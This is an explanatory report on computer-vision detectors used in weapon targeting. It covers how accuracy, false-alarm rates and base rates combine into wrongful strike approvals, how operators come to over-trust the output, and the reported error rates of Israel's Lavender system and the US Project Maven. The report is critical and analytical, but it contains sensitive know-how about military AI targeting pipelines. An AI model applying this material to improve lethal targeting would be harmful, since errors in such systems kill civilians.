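# Computer-vision object detection in weapon targeting: accuracy, false positives and operator over-trust

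## How a target detector works and how its errors are counted

An object detector is software that finds things in an image. It draws a box around each one and assigns it a class, such as "person" or "truck", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The same technique counts cars in traffic footage and spots pedestrians for self-driving vehicles. Armed forces run it on images from drones, satellites, thermal sights and vehicle cameras to find people, vehicles and equipment they may want to attack.

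Military engineers were working on this problem, under the name automatic target recognition, long before modern neural networks. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) divides the field into two arrangements according to who makes the final decision. A missile seeker that picks its own target in the last stretch of flight is fully automatic. In aided target recognition, the software only marks possible targets on a display, and a person decides what each mark is and what to do about it. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* counts most systems as aided in this wider sense.

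Target detectors are attractive because they are fast. Ratches, who wrote at the US Army Research Laboratory, cites tests in which a person aided by a detector found targets about ten times faster than a person alone. He also judged that people were still much better than software at telling a target from its surroundings. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2011, but in an aided system the software still finds possible targets quickly and a slower human operator is supposed to catch its mistakes. How well this works depends on the number and kind of mistakes that reach the operator.

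### From image to mark

When a drone's thermal camera records a frame showing two trucks under some trees, software first removes noise, corrects dead pixels and steadies the picture. The frame then passes through a neural network. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design in which the early layers pick out patterns of pixels and the later ones turn those patterns into boxes, classes and scores. Developers train the network beforehand on a large set of images in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes, adjusting its internal numbers until its output comes close to those labelled boxes.

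A detector's raw output may include five boxes on one truck, each a few pixels off from the next, and a low-scoring box on a warm rock. Many detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) explains that some newer designs, such as YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, do without this step. YOLOv10, for example, is trained to produce a single box per object.

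The display then shows only the boxes that score above a threshold someone has chosen, say 0.5. The operator sees two rectangles over the trees, each with a label and perhaps a number, and decides whether to look closer, move on or approve an attack. The operator may also see less detail than the software does. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of a recogniser that receives 120 finely graded frames a second while the person watches 30 coarser ones, so the screen the person uses to check a mark can lack the detail that produced it.

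The confidence score is easy to misread. According to the textbook chapter, a score of 0.8 for "tank" can be read as a probability only if the training images resemble those the detector now receives, and if the developers correctly guessed the mix of tanks, trucks and other classes (they often simply assume that all classes are equally common). Otherwise, boxes with a score of 0.8 may be right much less often than 80% of the time. Engineers call the agreement between stated confidence and actual success calibration, and a detector can lose it when conditions change. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) defines the score more loosely, as the probability that a box contains an object, and this usage is common.

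### What counts as a hit

To score a detector, testers need images in which analysts have already marked the targets. Testers call these marks the ground truth, though "expert opinion" would be a better name, according to the textbook chapter. Analysts have to decide whether an antenna, a dust trail or a bush in front of the target counts as part of it, and they make mistakes.

The testers also need a rule for when a box agrees with an answer. The usual one is intersection over union, or IoU:

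IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Most tests count an IoU of 0.5 or more as a match. A box that matches a real object and has the right class label is a true positive. A box that matches nothing, or has the wrong label, is a false positive, which military texts usually call a false alarm. A real target without a matching box is a miss. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) gives the standard rule that a detector can find each object only once, so a second box on the same truck is also a false positive.

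The overlap rule can be too harsh. Liezenga and colleagues found tanks that their detectors had located well enough but that scored badly, because the analysts' boxes included the gun barrel and the detectors' boxes left it out. They doubt that this matters much to a user who mainly wants to know that a vehicle is there. The rule can also be too harsh on very small objects. If a box 40 pixels square shifts sideways by two pixels, its IoU is still 0.90, but the same shift lowers the IoU of a box four pixels square to 0.33, and the test records both a false alarm and a miss. *Detecting and Tracking Small and Dense Moving Objects in Satellite Videos* (2021) therefore counts any overlap as a hit.

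A loose box does matter in some uses. Karlson and colleagues simulated a gun turret that aims at the centre of the detector's box, with stationary targets 500 to 3,000 metres away, and found that the detector was a significant source of aiming error. The right match rule therefore depends on whether a person will look at the box or a gun will aim at it. The same software will score differently in tests that use different match rules.

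### Precision, recall and the threshold

With hits, false alarms and misses defined, two ratios follow:

Precision = true positives ÷ all boxes drawn

Recall = true positives ÷ all real targets

Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are correct. Recall, which military texts call the probability of detection, is the share of real targets that the detector marks. Neither means much without the other. According to the textbook chapter, a detector can always reach 100% recall by declaring a target at every pixel.

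Suppose that 100 images hold 200 vehicles, and that testers run one detector over them at two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes drawn | 220 | 150 |
| Boxes that match a vehicle | 170 | 140 |
| False positives | 50 | 10 |
| Missed vehicles | 30 | 60 |
| Precision | 77% | 93% |
| Recall | 85% | 70% |
| False boxes per image | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The detector is the same in both columns, and only the threshold differs. Raising it removed 70 boxes, of which 40 were wrong and 30 were right, so the false boxes fell to a fifth and the misses doubled. A higher threshold normally raises precision and lowers recall. Karlson and colleagues point out that it can never raise recall, because it can remove correct boxes but cannot add any, while precision may rise or fall depending on which boxes are removed.

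Which column is better depends on the job. An analyst with an afternoon to check every mark can tolerate 50 false ones to avoid missing 30 more vehicles. Someone with a few seconds before firing might well choose the other setting. Precision also depends on the scene. Over countryside with hardly any vehicles, the same detector would draw fewer correct boxes and perhaps just as many false ones. This is why the base rate, the share of scanned objects that really are targets, matters so much.

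### False alarm rates

The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the detector wrongly marks. It is easily confused with the share of marks that are wrong, which is often a hundred or more times larger.

The false-alarm rate is also hard to define, because an image of a hillside contains no definite number of things that are not trucks. The textbook chapter describes the usual workaround, which is to cut the image into tiles the size of an average target and count each tile as one opportunity for a false alarm, but it adds that this makes little sense for a view with sky, trees and a horizon. The rate makes more sense when the test uses a fixed set of small cut-out pictures, some of targets and some of other things.

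At 1,000 tiles to an image, the tile method divides the example's images into 100,000 tiles, about 99,800 of which contain no vehicle. At the lower threshold, the detector wrongly marks 50 of those, a false positive rate of 0.05%. A manufacturer could truthfully report this rate even though 23% of the detector's marks are wrong.

Because of this, military testers mostly count false alarms against a measurable quantity, such as per image, per hour, per square kilometre of ground or per square degree of view. Ratches reports that square kilometres are usual for sensors in aircraft and square degrees for sensors on the ground, where the view runs to the horizon and nobody can say how much ground it covers. The hourly count depends on how often the detector reads an image. Half a false box per image comes to 1,800 an hour at one image a second. On video, one rock can set off 30 false alarms in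 a second, and the testers have to decide whether that is 30 errors or one. Low rates are very expensive to confirm. By the textbook chapter's estimate, testers checking a claim of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would have to establish what everything is in an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

### Curves, and why "accuracy" is ambiguous

Each confidence threshold gives one detection rate and one false alarm rate, so testers often plot the results across all thresholds. To draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, they sort the detector's marks by confidence and go down the list from the top. Each correct mark moves the curve up and each false alarm moves it right. A good detector's curve climbs steeply before it moves far to the right.

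Two detectors' curves can cross, in which case one detector is better when false alarms must be rare and the other is better when more are acceptable. The area under the curve is a popular one-number summary, but it doesn't show this difference, since curves with different shapes can have equal areas. The curve also depends on the images used to produce it. The textbook chapter warns that a threshold carried over to an operational system is not guaranteed to give the same performance on new data, and Ratches calls this dependence "the bane of the ATR technology".

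Computer-vision researchers tend to plot precision against recall instead, which spares them from counting non-targets. Average precision is the area under that curve:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

where P(R) is the precision at recall R. The real curve zigzags, because each false alarm lowers precision while recall stays put, so scorers first smooth it by giving every point the best precision found at that recall or any higher one. Mean average precision, or mAP, averages the result over all classes. The label mAP@0.5 means that an IoU of 0.5 counted as a match. The label mAP@0.5:0.95 means that the testers repeated the exercise at ten match levels from 0.5 to 0.95 and took the average, which is much harder on sloppy boxes.

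Average precision is useful for ranking algorithms, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that it is less informative about how a detector will behave at the one threshold set for its use. An average precision of 29% does not mean that 29% of the detections are correct.

All this leaves a bare "accuracy" figure with very little meaning. For the lower threshold in the example, it might be:

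- 77%, if the speaker means precision
- 85%, if the speaker means recall
- 68%, if the speaker divides the 170 correct boxes by all boxes and missed vehicles together (250)
- 99.92%, if the speaker counts tiles, by which method a detector that never drew a box would score 99.8%

It might also be the share of detected vehicles that received the right class, a figure that leaves out misses and false alarms. Combining precision and recall into one number does not help much. The F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is 81% at the lower threshold and 80% at the higher, although the number of false boxes differs fivefold. F1 also depends on what the scorer counts. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports an F1 for one method of 0.19 by pixels and 0.41 by whole targets on the same data.

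Published studies of military target detection don't share a standard set of performance measures. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports mAP, precision and recall. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review, treats probability of detection as the field's main operational measure and pairs it with a false-alarm rate. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers working with radar imagery have moved from probabilities of detection and false alarm towards accuracy and average precision. It also finds that recent methods score close to the maximum on the field's classic test sets.

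Detectors can perform very differently on unfamiliar images, as a trial by Liezenga and colleagues shows. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and several European institutes and defence companies, ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from a private military collection. The frames contain tanks, armoured carriers, howitzers, civilian cars and people, some in Norwegian snow and some filmed from the air in France. The best detector, a version of RT-DETR, reached an average precision of 29.3% at an IoU of 0.5 and 15.9% on the stricter averaged measure. No detector reached 10% on the stricter measure for small objects seen from the air, meaning those under about 32 pixels across. Large, clearly visible people were the easiest to detect, with the best scores passing 60%.

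Those results are poor, but the software had been trained only on civilian pictures, and the paper concludes that military detectors still need military training images. These results are not estimates for any fielded weapon. Figures for fielded systems are mostly secret, and Ratches wrote that he could not give precise ones in an unclassified article.

### Three kinds of error

For someone who has to decide on an attack, false marks are not all alike.

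The detector may mark something that is not a person or vehicle, such as a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees. Every standard scoring method counts this as a false positive.

A detector may find a real object but give it the wrong class, so that a bus appears on the display as a tank. Standard scores count this as both a false "tank" and a missed "bus" if the test keeps the two classes separate. Testers can show these mix-ups in a confusion matrix, a table with the true classes down the side and the reported classes along the top. But many tests merge classes. Liezenga and colleagues had to put tanks and civilian cars into a single "vehicle" class because the civilian training images contained no tanks. For detectors with a longer list of classes, they also converted "ambulance" and "fire truck" to "vehicle". Merging classes this way removes confusion between buses and tanks from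 the score without making it any less common. The team acknowledges that a human operator would have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat.

A detector can also correctly identify a person or vehicle that is not a lawful target. It may label a farmer "person", or label a T-72 on its own side "T-72". No standard score counts this as an error, because the ground truth records only what each object is, not whether it may be attacked. Suppose that 20 of the 140 correct boxes at the higher threshold are on civilian vehicles. Precision is still 93% (140 of 150), but at most 80% of the boxes (120 of 150) are on lawful targets, and the test report would not show that share.

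Target-recognition engineers divide the task into levels. Detection means establishing that something of possible interest is there, recognition means telling a tank from a truck, and identification means telling an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72. Some programmes add a level called classification between detection and recognition, which means telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones. Ratches found that performance falls off significantly at levels above detection, so a good detection score does not show that a system identifies targets well.

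The meanings of the words also vary from one programme to the next. *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions an American project on telling friend from foe in which "identifying" a person on foot meant establishing that he was carrying a large weapon rather than a plank or a farm tool. At the gate of a military base, it could mean knowing his name. Neither kind of identification would establish whether he is a lawful target. Ratches thought that working out a person's intent was one of the hardest tasks soldiers were now asking such systems to do.

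The chapter raises the same difficulty about vehicles. If a military truck is a target, testers must decide whether a detector should gain or lose points for marking the civilian version. They sometimes label such objects "don't care" items, which don't affect the score. This is fair to the developer, who never claimed the detector could tell the two versions apart, but it also means that the test may not penalize a detector for marking a civilian truck, even though that error could get the driver killed.

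### The person at the display

The operator is left to catch errors of this last kind, along with any others that pass the threshold. Researchers who study operators have names for the ways this goes wrong.

Over-trust is relying on a system more than its reliability in the current conditions warrants. For example, habitually accepting the detector's marks might do little harm in open desert but be over-trust in a town. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It leads to an error of commission when the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, and to an error of omission when the operator fails to act because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

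The threshold affects which of these an operator is likely to commit. At the lower setting in the example, an operator who approves every box makes 50 errors of commission. At the higher setting, the same operator makes 10, but one who looks only where there are boxes overlooks 60 vehicles. An operator who no longer believes the display loses the benefit of 170 correct boxes at the lower setting, or 140 at the higher.

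Ratches writes that false alarms in ground combat can be so frequent that the operator switches the aid off. He does not treat this as foolish. Each false mark takes up time, and a crew that fires at one gives away its position. Whether switching off is algorithm aversion or good judgement depends on how often the marks were right in that place, and the operator seldom has a measured figure for that.

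## How a small error rate becomes a number of wrongful engagements

A false mark on a display harms nobody until someone acts on it. How many false marks end in an approved attack depends on the number of objects the detector scans, the share of them that are not targets, the false positive rate, and the chance that the operator accepts a false mark. The product of these is the number of wrongful approvals to expect on average:

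W = N × (1 − b) × f × a

If a system scans N objects and a share b of them (the base rate) are targets, then N × (1 − b) are non-targets. The system falsely marks a share f of these non-targets (the false positive rate), and operators accept a share a of the false marks. The number of wrongful approvals is therefore N × (1 − b) × f × a.

The weapon must also hit to do harm, so the expected number of wrongful hits is W × h, where h is the chance of a hit. This leaves out bystanders who die near a lawful target, and people who die because the target has moved. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes an Israeli strike in November 2023 on a money changer with links to the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Intelligence officers had last checked his whereabouts seven hours before the strike.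 He had since left, and the strike killed two women. The formula would not include their deaths, because nobody had misidentified the man.

### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector scans 100,000 objects, of which 1% are lawful targets. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%.

There are 1,000 targets, and the detector marks 900 of them. There are 99,000 non-targets, and it marks 1,980 of those. The operators therefore see 2,880 marks, of which only 31% are right. The general rule, with r for recall, is:

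Precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The detector in the example marks 90% of targets and 2% of non-targets, so its marking rate is 45 times higher for targets than for non-targets. But non-targets outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so most marks are false.

If the operators accept 95% of the true marks and reject 90% of the false ones, they approve 855 right attacks and 198 wrong ones, so 19% of the attacks they approve are wrong. If they reject only half of the false marks, they approve 990 wrong attacks, more than the number of right ones.

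The acceptance rates are as invented as everything else here, although researchers have measured real ones by giving people wrong target identifications.

### Changing one factor at a time

In the table below, N stays at 100,000, recall at 90% and the acceptance of true marks at 95%.

| Case | False marks | Share of marks that are right | Right approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (1% targets, 2% false positive rate, 10% of false marks accepted) | 1,980 | 31% | 855 | 198 |
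| Operators accept 50% of false marks | 1,980 | 31% | 855 | 990 |
| Operators accept 5% of false marks | 1,980 | 31% | 855 | 99 |
| Half the objects are targets | 1,000 | 98% | 42,750 | 100 |
| 0.1% of the objects are targets | 1,998 | 4% | 86 | 200 |
| False positive rate of 0.2% | 198 | 82% | 855 | 20 |
| False positive rate of 0.2%, and operators accept 50% of false marks | 198 | 82% | 855 | 99 |

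The base rate affects the share of marks that are right much more than it affects the number of wrong approvals. When half the objects are targets, 98% of the marks are right, but wrong approvals only fall from 198 to 100, because there are still 50,000 non-targets that could be wrongly marked. A tester who uses pictures half of which show targets will truthfully report that 98% of the detector's marks are right. With the same detector at the same threshold, 31% of marks will be right in countryside where one object in a hundred is a target, and 4% where one in a thousand is.

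An operator who learned to accept the display's marks on a front line where half the vehicles were military would trust the same display too much in a town, where a smaller share of vehicles are military.

The formula multiplies the false positive rate by the operators' acceptance rate, so the same proportional cut in either one reduces wrong approvals equally. A detector with a tenth of the false positives leads to 99 wrong approvals if operators accept half of its false marks, the same number as the old detector if they accept 5%. An army that buys the better detector but gives its operators less time to check may therefore gain nothing. The acceptance rate may also rise without anyone intending it. If operators relax because the new detector is usually right, and accept 50% of false marks instead of 10%, a tenfold cut in false positives only halves the number of wrong approvals.

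Wrong approvals also grow in proportion to the number of objects scanned, which programmes such as the US military's Project Maven exist to increase. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) describes an Israeli system called Habsora, or the Gospel, which combines several kinds of intelligence to suggest targets and is not simply an image detector. According to the article, the former military chief Aviv Kochavi said that the system produced 100 targets in one day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza, compared with 50 a year previously. Sustained for a year, that rate would produce 730 times as many targets. The article rightly warns that these are suggestions, not strikes. But if the staff who check them do not also grow 730-fold, each suggestion gets less of their time, and the acceptance rate is likely to rise along with the volume.

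The formula works only if "target" means a lawful target in every term, and standard test scores do not record whether a target is lawful. Suppose that 2,000 of the 99,000 non-targets in the starting case are civilian trucks of the same model as the army's. The detector will mark about 90% of them, as it does the army's, which adds 1,800 marks to the 1,940 it makes on the other 97,000 non-targets. If the operator accepts 10% of these marks, wrong approvals rise from 198 to 374. The real number is probably higher, because an operator who sees the right model of truck on the screen has little reason to reject it.

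### Objects, frames and repeated passes

The error rate and the count in the formula must use the same unit, either objects or frames. Mixing the two can change the result by a very large amount.

At 30 frames a second, a camera takes 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector that draws a false box in 0.1% of frames produces 108 frames with false boxes every hour. The operator may never see most of these boxes, because tracking software can follow each box from one frame to the next and display it only if it lasts, for instance, three frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, three in a row would happen once in a billion tries, or about once a year of continuous filming.

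Successive frames are not independent, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture. The 108 false frames might be 108 brief flickers, all of which the tracker removes, or one warm rock that stayed in view for 3.6 seconds and reached the operator as a steady, convincing mark. The rate per frame is the same in both cases. The useful unit for counting wrongful approvals is the mark the operator sees after tracking.

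Repeated passes raise the count in a similar way. Suppose a drone flies over the same town every day for 30 days, and its detector has a false positive rate of 2% per car per day. If each day's errors are independent, each civilian car has a 45% chance of being falsely marked at least once during the month (1 − 0.98³⁰). If the detector makes the same mistakes every day, 2% of the cars get 30 false marks each. An operator who judged every mark afresh and accepted 10% of the false ones would approve an attack on about 96% of those cars during the month (1 − 0.9³⁰). A real operator might remember rejecting the same car the day before, but an operator on the next shift would not know about the rejection unless someone had recorded it.

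### Errors that repeat

W is an average, and the actual number of wrong approvals can differ greatly from it. If the errors in the starting case were independent of one another, that number would have a standard deviation of about 14 and would nearly always fall between 155 and 240.

Detectors do not make errors like that. A network that has mistaken one water tanker for a missile launcher will probably mistake the next one too, because the pixels are similar and the network has not changed in between. One town may have 300 such tankers and the next town none. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, by

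1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of similar objects in a group and ρ is the correlation between errors within the group, from 0 for none to 1 for errors that always occur together. With groups of 500 and a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises from 14 to about 141. The average is still 198, but a total of 60 or 340 would be unremarkable.

Weather and terrain can affect everything in view at once. Take a detector whose false positive rate is 1% on 19 days out of 20 and 21% on the remaining day, perhaps after snow. Its average is 2%, the same as in the starting case. With 100,000 objects a day and 10% acceptance, there are 99 wrong approvals on an ordinary day and 2,079 on the snowy one. A test without snow would produce a false positive rate of 1% and no sign of the higher rate. Operators faced with 20,000 false marks might well notice the problem and switch the detector off.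 A smaller jump, to 4% or 5%, would be harder to spot.

Copies of the software also share errors. If a hundred drones run the same network, they will tend to misidentify the same tanker, so a second drone's detection adds little evidence that the first was right. A hundred human spotters would also make mistakes, but not all the same ones. An advantage of shared software is that once engineers find the cause of an error, they can correct every copy with one update, although a bad update can also quickly degrade every copy.

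The same reasoning applies to human reviewers. If two reviewers each accept 10% of false marks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false marks get past both. But if both look at the same blurred picture, whatever fools the first will often fool the second, and the share that gets past both may be close to 10%. Extra reviewers help most when they have information the earlier ones lacked.

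### The reported 10% error rate of Lavender

The best-known error rate in this field is that of Lavender, an Israeli military intelligence database of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender ranks people from data and does not detect objects in images, so it is relevant here only for what it shows about scale and human checking.

The first detailed account of Lavender came in April 2024 from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli publications that had interviewed six intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to a militant group, and at one point listed up to 37,000 people. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who has co-written a paper on Lavender, lists phone locations, payments, family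 ties, video surveillance and satellite images among the available data. Images may therefore have contributed to a score, but the output is a ranking of people. The interview's introduction describes Lavender as detecting people and vehicles in real time, which does not match what Rehak and his co-author then describe.

The 10% figure is the share of the system's marks that were wrong, not the false positive rate. According to the +972 text, as reproduced on the website iSideWith, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had already selected. They judged that it was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. This is a precision of 90%, which already accounts for the base rate.

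Confusing the share of listed people who were listed by mistake with the false positive rate would greatly change the result. If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, that is 3,700 errors. Gaza had roughly two million inhabitants, so if nearly all of them received a score, 3,700 errors is a false positive rate of about 0.2%. A false positive rate of 10% would have put some 200,000 people on the list by mistake.

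With 3,700 wrong entries, the expected number of wrongful approvals is 3,700 × a, if every entry came up for a decision:

- 3,700 if the officers accepted every wrong entry
- 1,850 if they accepted half
- 185 if they accepted 5%

None of these figures is an estimate of deaths, because a listed person may never be attacked, and a strike can miss its target or kill the target's family as well. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that two of the officers alleged that early rules allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior operative. At that rate, the bystanders killed would far outnumber the people misidentified, and they would also die in attacks on correctly identified militants.

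The 10% figure is also uncertain. It comes from an internal assessment that anonymous officers described to journalists, and nobody independent has audited it. If the sample of "several hundred" was 300, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The check was of affiliation, which does not settle whether a person may lawfully be attacked. Longreads (2024), quoting the original investigation, reports that Lavender was known to mark some people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

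A figure from one fortnight also might not hold for the months that followed. Taylor Kate Woodcock, the legal researcher who wrote the paper with Rehak, says that users could set the score above which a person counted as a target. Lowering that threshold would lengthen the list and probably raise the share of errors. People's behaviour also changed. Human Rights Watch found Israeli military publications that described treating frequent changes of phone or address as a sign of militancy, although it could not establish exactly what data Lavender used. Many civilians change phone and address when bombing drives them from their homes.

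Lavender's errors seem to have had a shared cause. According to one source cited by Common Dreams, most came from phones that had passed to someone else. This is a real example of the repeated error described in the previous section, since anything that makes people hand on their phones, such as poverty, displacement or fear of surveillance, will produce many wrong entries together.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds checking each person, and according to the investigation the purpose was just to make sure the target was male. That check would catch the error if a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to his brother. Checking all 37,000 people on the list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or five weeks of work for one officer, compared with 37,000 hours at an hour each.

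### The denial and the later reporting

The Israeli military rejects this account. In an April 2024 statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". A spokesman said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve each target (UPI, 2024).

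The dispute revived in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the first report, and Rachel Szor. In *'No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm'*, an unnamed military source told the news agency JNS that a strike passes through intelligence work, planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a further assessment as new information arrives. He also complained that the film's witnesses mostly saw only the intelligence stage. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military issued a longer rebuttal on 1 October, repeating that Lavender assists analysts and that AI never selected targets independently.

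If the military is right, few of the wrong entries became approved attacks, because other people investigated each case separately. The number of stages does not prove this, because a lawyer who reviews a file built on the wrong phone will see a consistent file. The final assessment could catch the error because it draws on information that the first analyst did not have, but only if that information helps establish who the person is.

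The film adds less evidence than its 24 anonymous witnesses might suggest. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the witnesses discuss different subjects, so they do not all corroborate one another, and that the filmmakers neither verified the testimony independently nor asked the military to respond.

Kingsley's investigation is the most useful evidence on how much checking took place. It draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped vet, approve or strike targets. It describes Lavender more modestly than +972 did, as one of several long-standing databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, some of them out of date. Officers used separate automated systems to match phones to homes and flag calls for soldiers to listen to.

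At least eight officers told the newspaper that the amount of checking varied between units. Some officers would confirm a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The investigation also found pressure to work faster. The air force had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and five officers said many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of new ones each day.

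The first accounts therefore seem to have been accurate for some units but not for all. An average acceptance rate hides how much the differences between units matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fifth of the wrong entries go to units that accept every listing and the rest go to units that accept 5% of the wrong ones. Together the units accept 24% of the wrong entries, and those that accept every listing account for 83% of these wrongful approvals. An inspector who visited only the careful units would conclude that the checks worked. The real shares are unknown outside the Israeli military, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, argues that nobody can fully test the reported claims, including those of +972, without access to the military's systems.

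## Project Maven and an Air Force missile detector: accuracy in tests and in new conditions

Project Maven is the US military's best-known programme for finding targets with AI. Unlike Lavender, it detects objects in images, and several figures for its accuracy are public. Most of them come from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg News, who wrote an article on Maven in 2024 and a book, *Project Maven*, in 2026. Reviews of the book and interviews with her mostly repeat her reporting, so a figure that appears in several of them may still have only one source.

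### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

In 2017, American drones were filming far more video than anyone could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) mentions five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, approved Maven that April after a demonstration described in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. For $120,000, a start-up had trained a model to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

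The first accuracy figures date from that December. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that a team of 12 had run detection software on video from ScanEagle, a small drone, at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. After a few days, the software was correctly identifying people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after several updates, this had risen to about 80%. The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived video from elsewhere in the region. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals.

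The article does not explain what the 60% and 80% figures measure. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections, in Somalia, were wrong more than half the time. Both claims could be true of the same software. Suppose 100 objects pass under the drone, and the detector correctly identifies 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around rocks and bushes. An official could say that it identified objects correctly 80% of the time, although only 80 of its 180 boxes (44%) were right.

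False detections were common. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, early detectors labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. The special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it.

They later had reasons to reconnect it. During one live raid, a detector marked a person hiding in bushes whom the human analysts had all missed. Another time, just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it marked him in less than a second. A detector with many false positives can still protect bystanders if someone looks at the mark in time and recognises the person as a bystander.

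Google supplied some of the early detectors and was meant to build the display as well, but it decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data company, then built most of what became the Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence from many sources on one map. The detectors are separate from that system and came from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. *Point, click, destroy* says that the programme narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Any published accuracy figure for Maven therefore applies only to a particular detector at a particular place and date.

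From 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to practise finding artillery targets, and Maven's developers began training detectors on satellite images. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest". Kraus counts 70 of these on some days and 267 on the busiest. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. NATO bought its own version of the Smart System in 2025.

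### What the operator sees and approves

Maven's first display was hard to use. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the detector processed each video frame separately, so boxes flickered on and off as it found and lost the same object. The team also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering him with a coloured blob. A blob is easier to notice, but it could hide an object on his shoulder that the analyst would need to see to judge whether he was armed.

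The newer display is a map. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Manson's 2024 article, describes yellow outlines around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places that must not be attacked. The blue outlines could prevent some errors that a detector would miss, since it can identify a school only if somebody has trained it to recognise schools or entered that building on a list. The outlines depend on the list being complete and up to date.

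OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which software scanned satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm that it had found a tank. The soldiers, looking at the same images, agreed. The system then sent a rocket launcher an instruction to fire, and the rocket destroyed the tank. The target was a decommissioned tank on the army's own training ground, so the soldiers only had to decide whether it was a tank. In a war, they would also have to find out whose it was, whether it still worked and who was near it, and a satellite picture may not show any of this.

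Manson counted six points at which a person took part in the corps's decision process. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person had become more of a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. But a commander who receives a target with a location, label and proposed weapon will find it hard to judge how carefully anyone checked the label.

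### The 60% and 84% figures

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Manson's 2024 article. According to the version carried by Nordot, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60%, or 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which also summarizes the article, gives the same 60% and 84% but applies them to "objects" in general and describes the people as analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

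The 60% figure is given without a definition, so it could be the software's recall, its precision, or the share of objects it named correctly after someone had found them.

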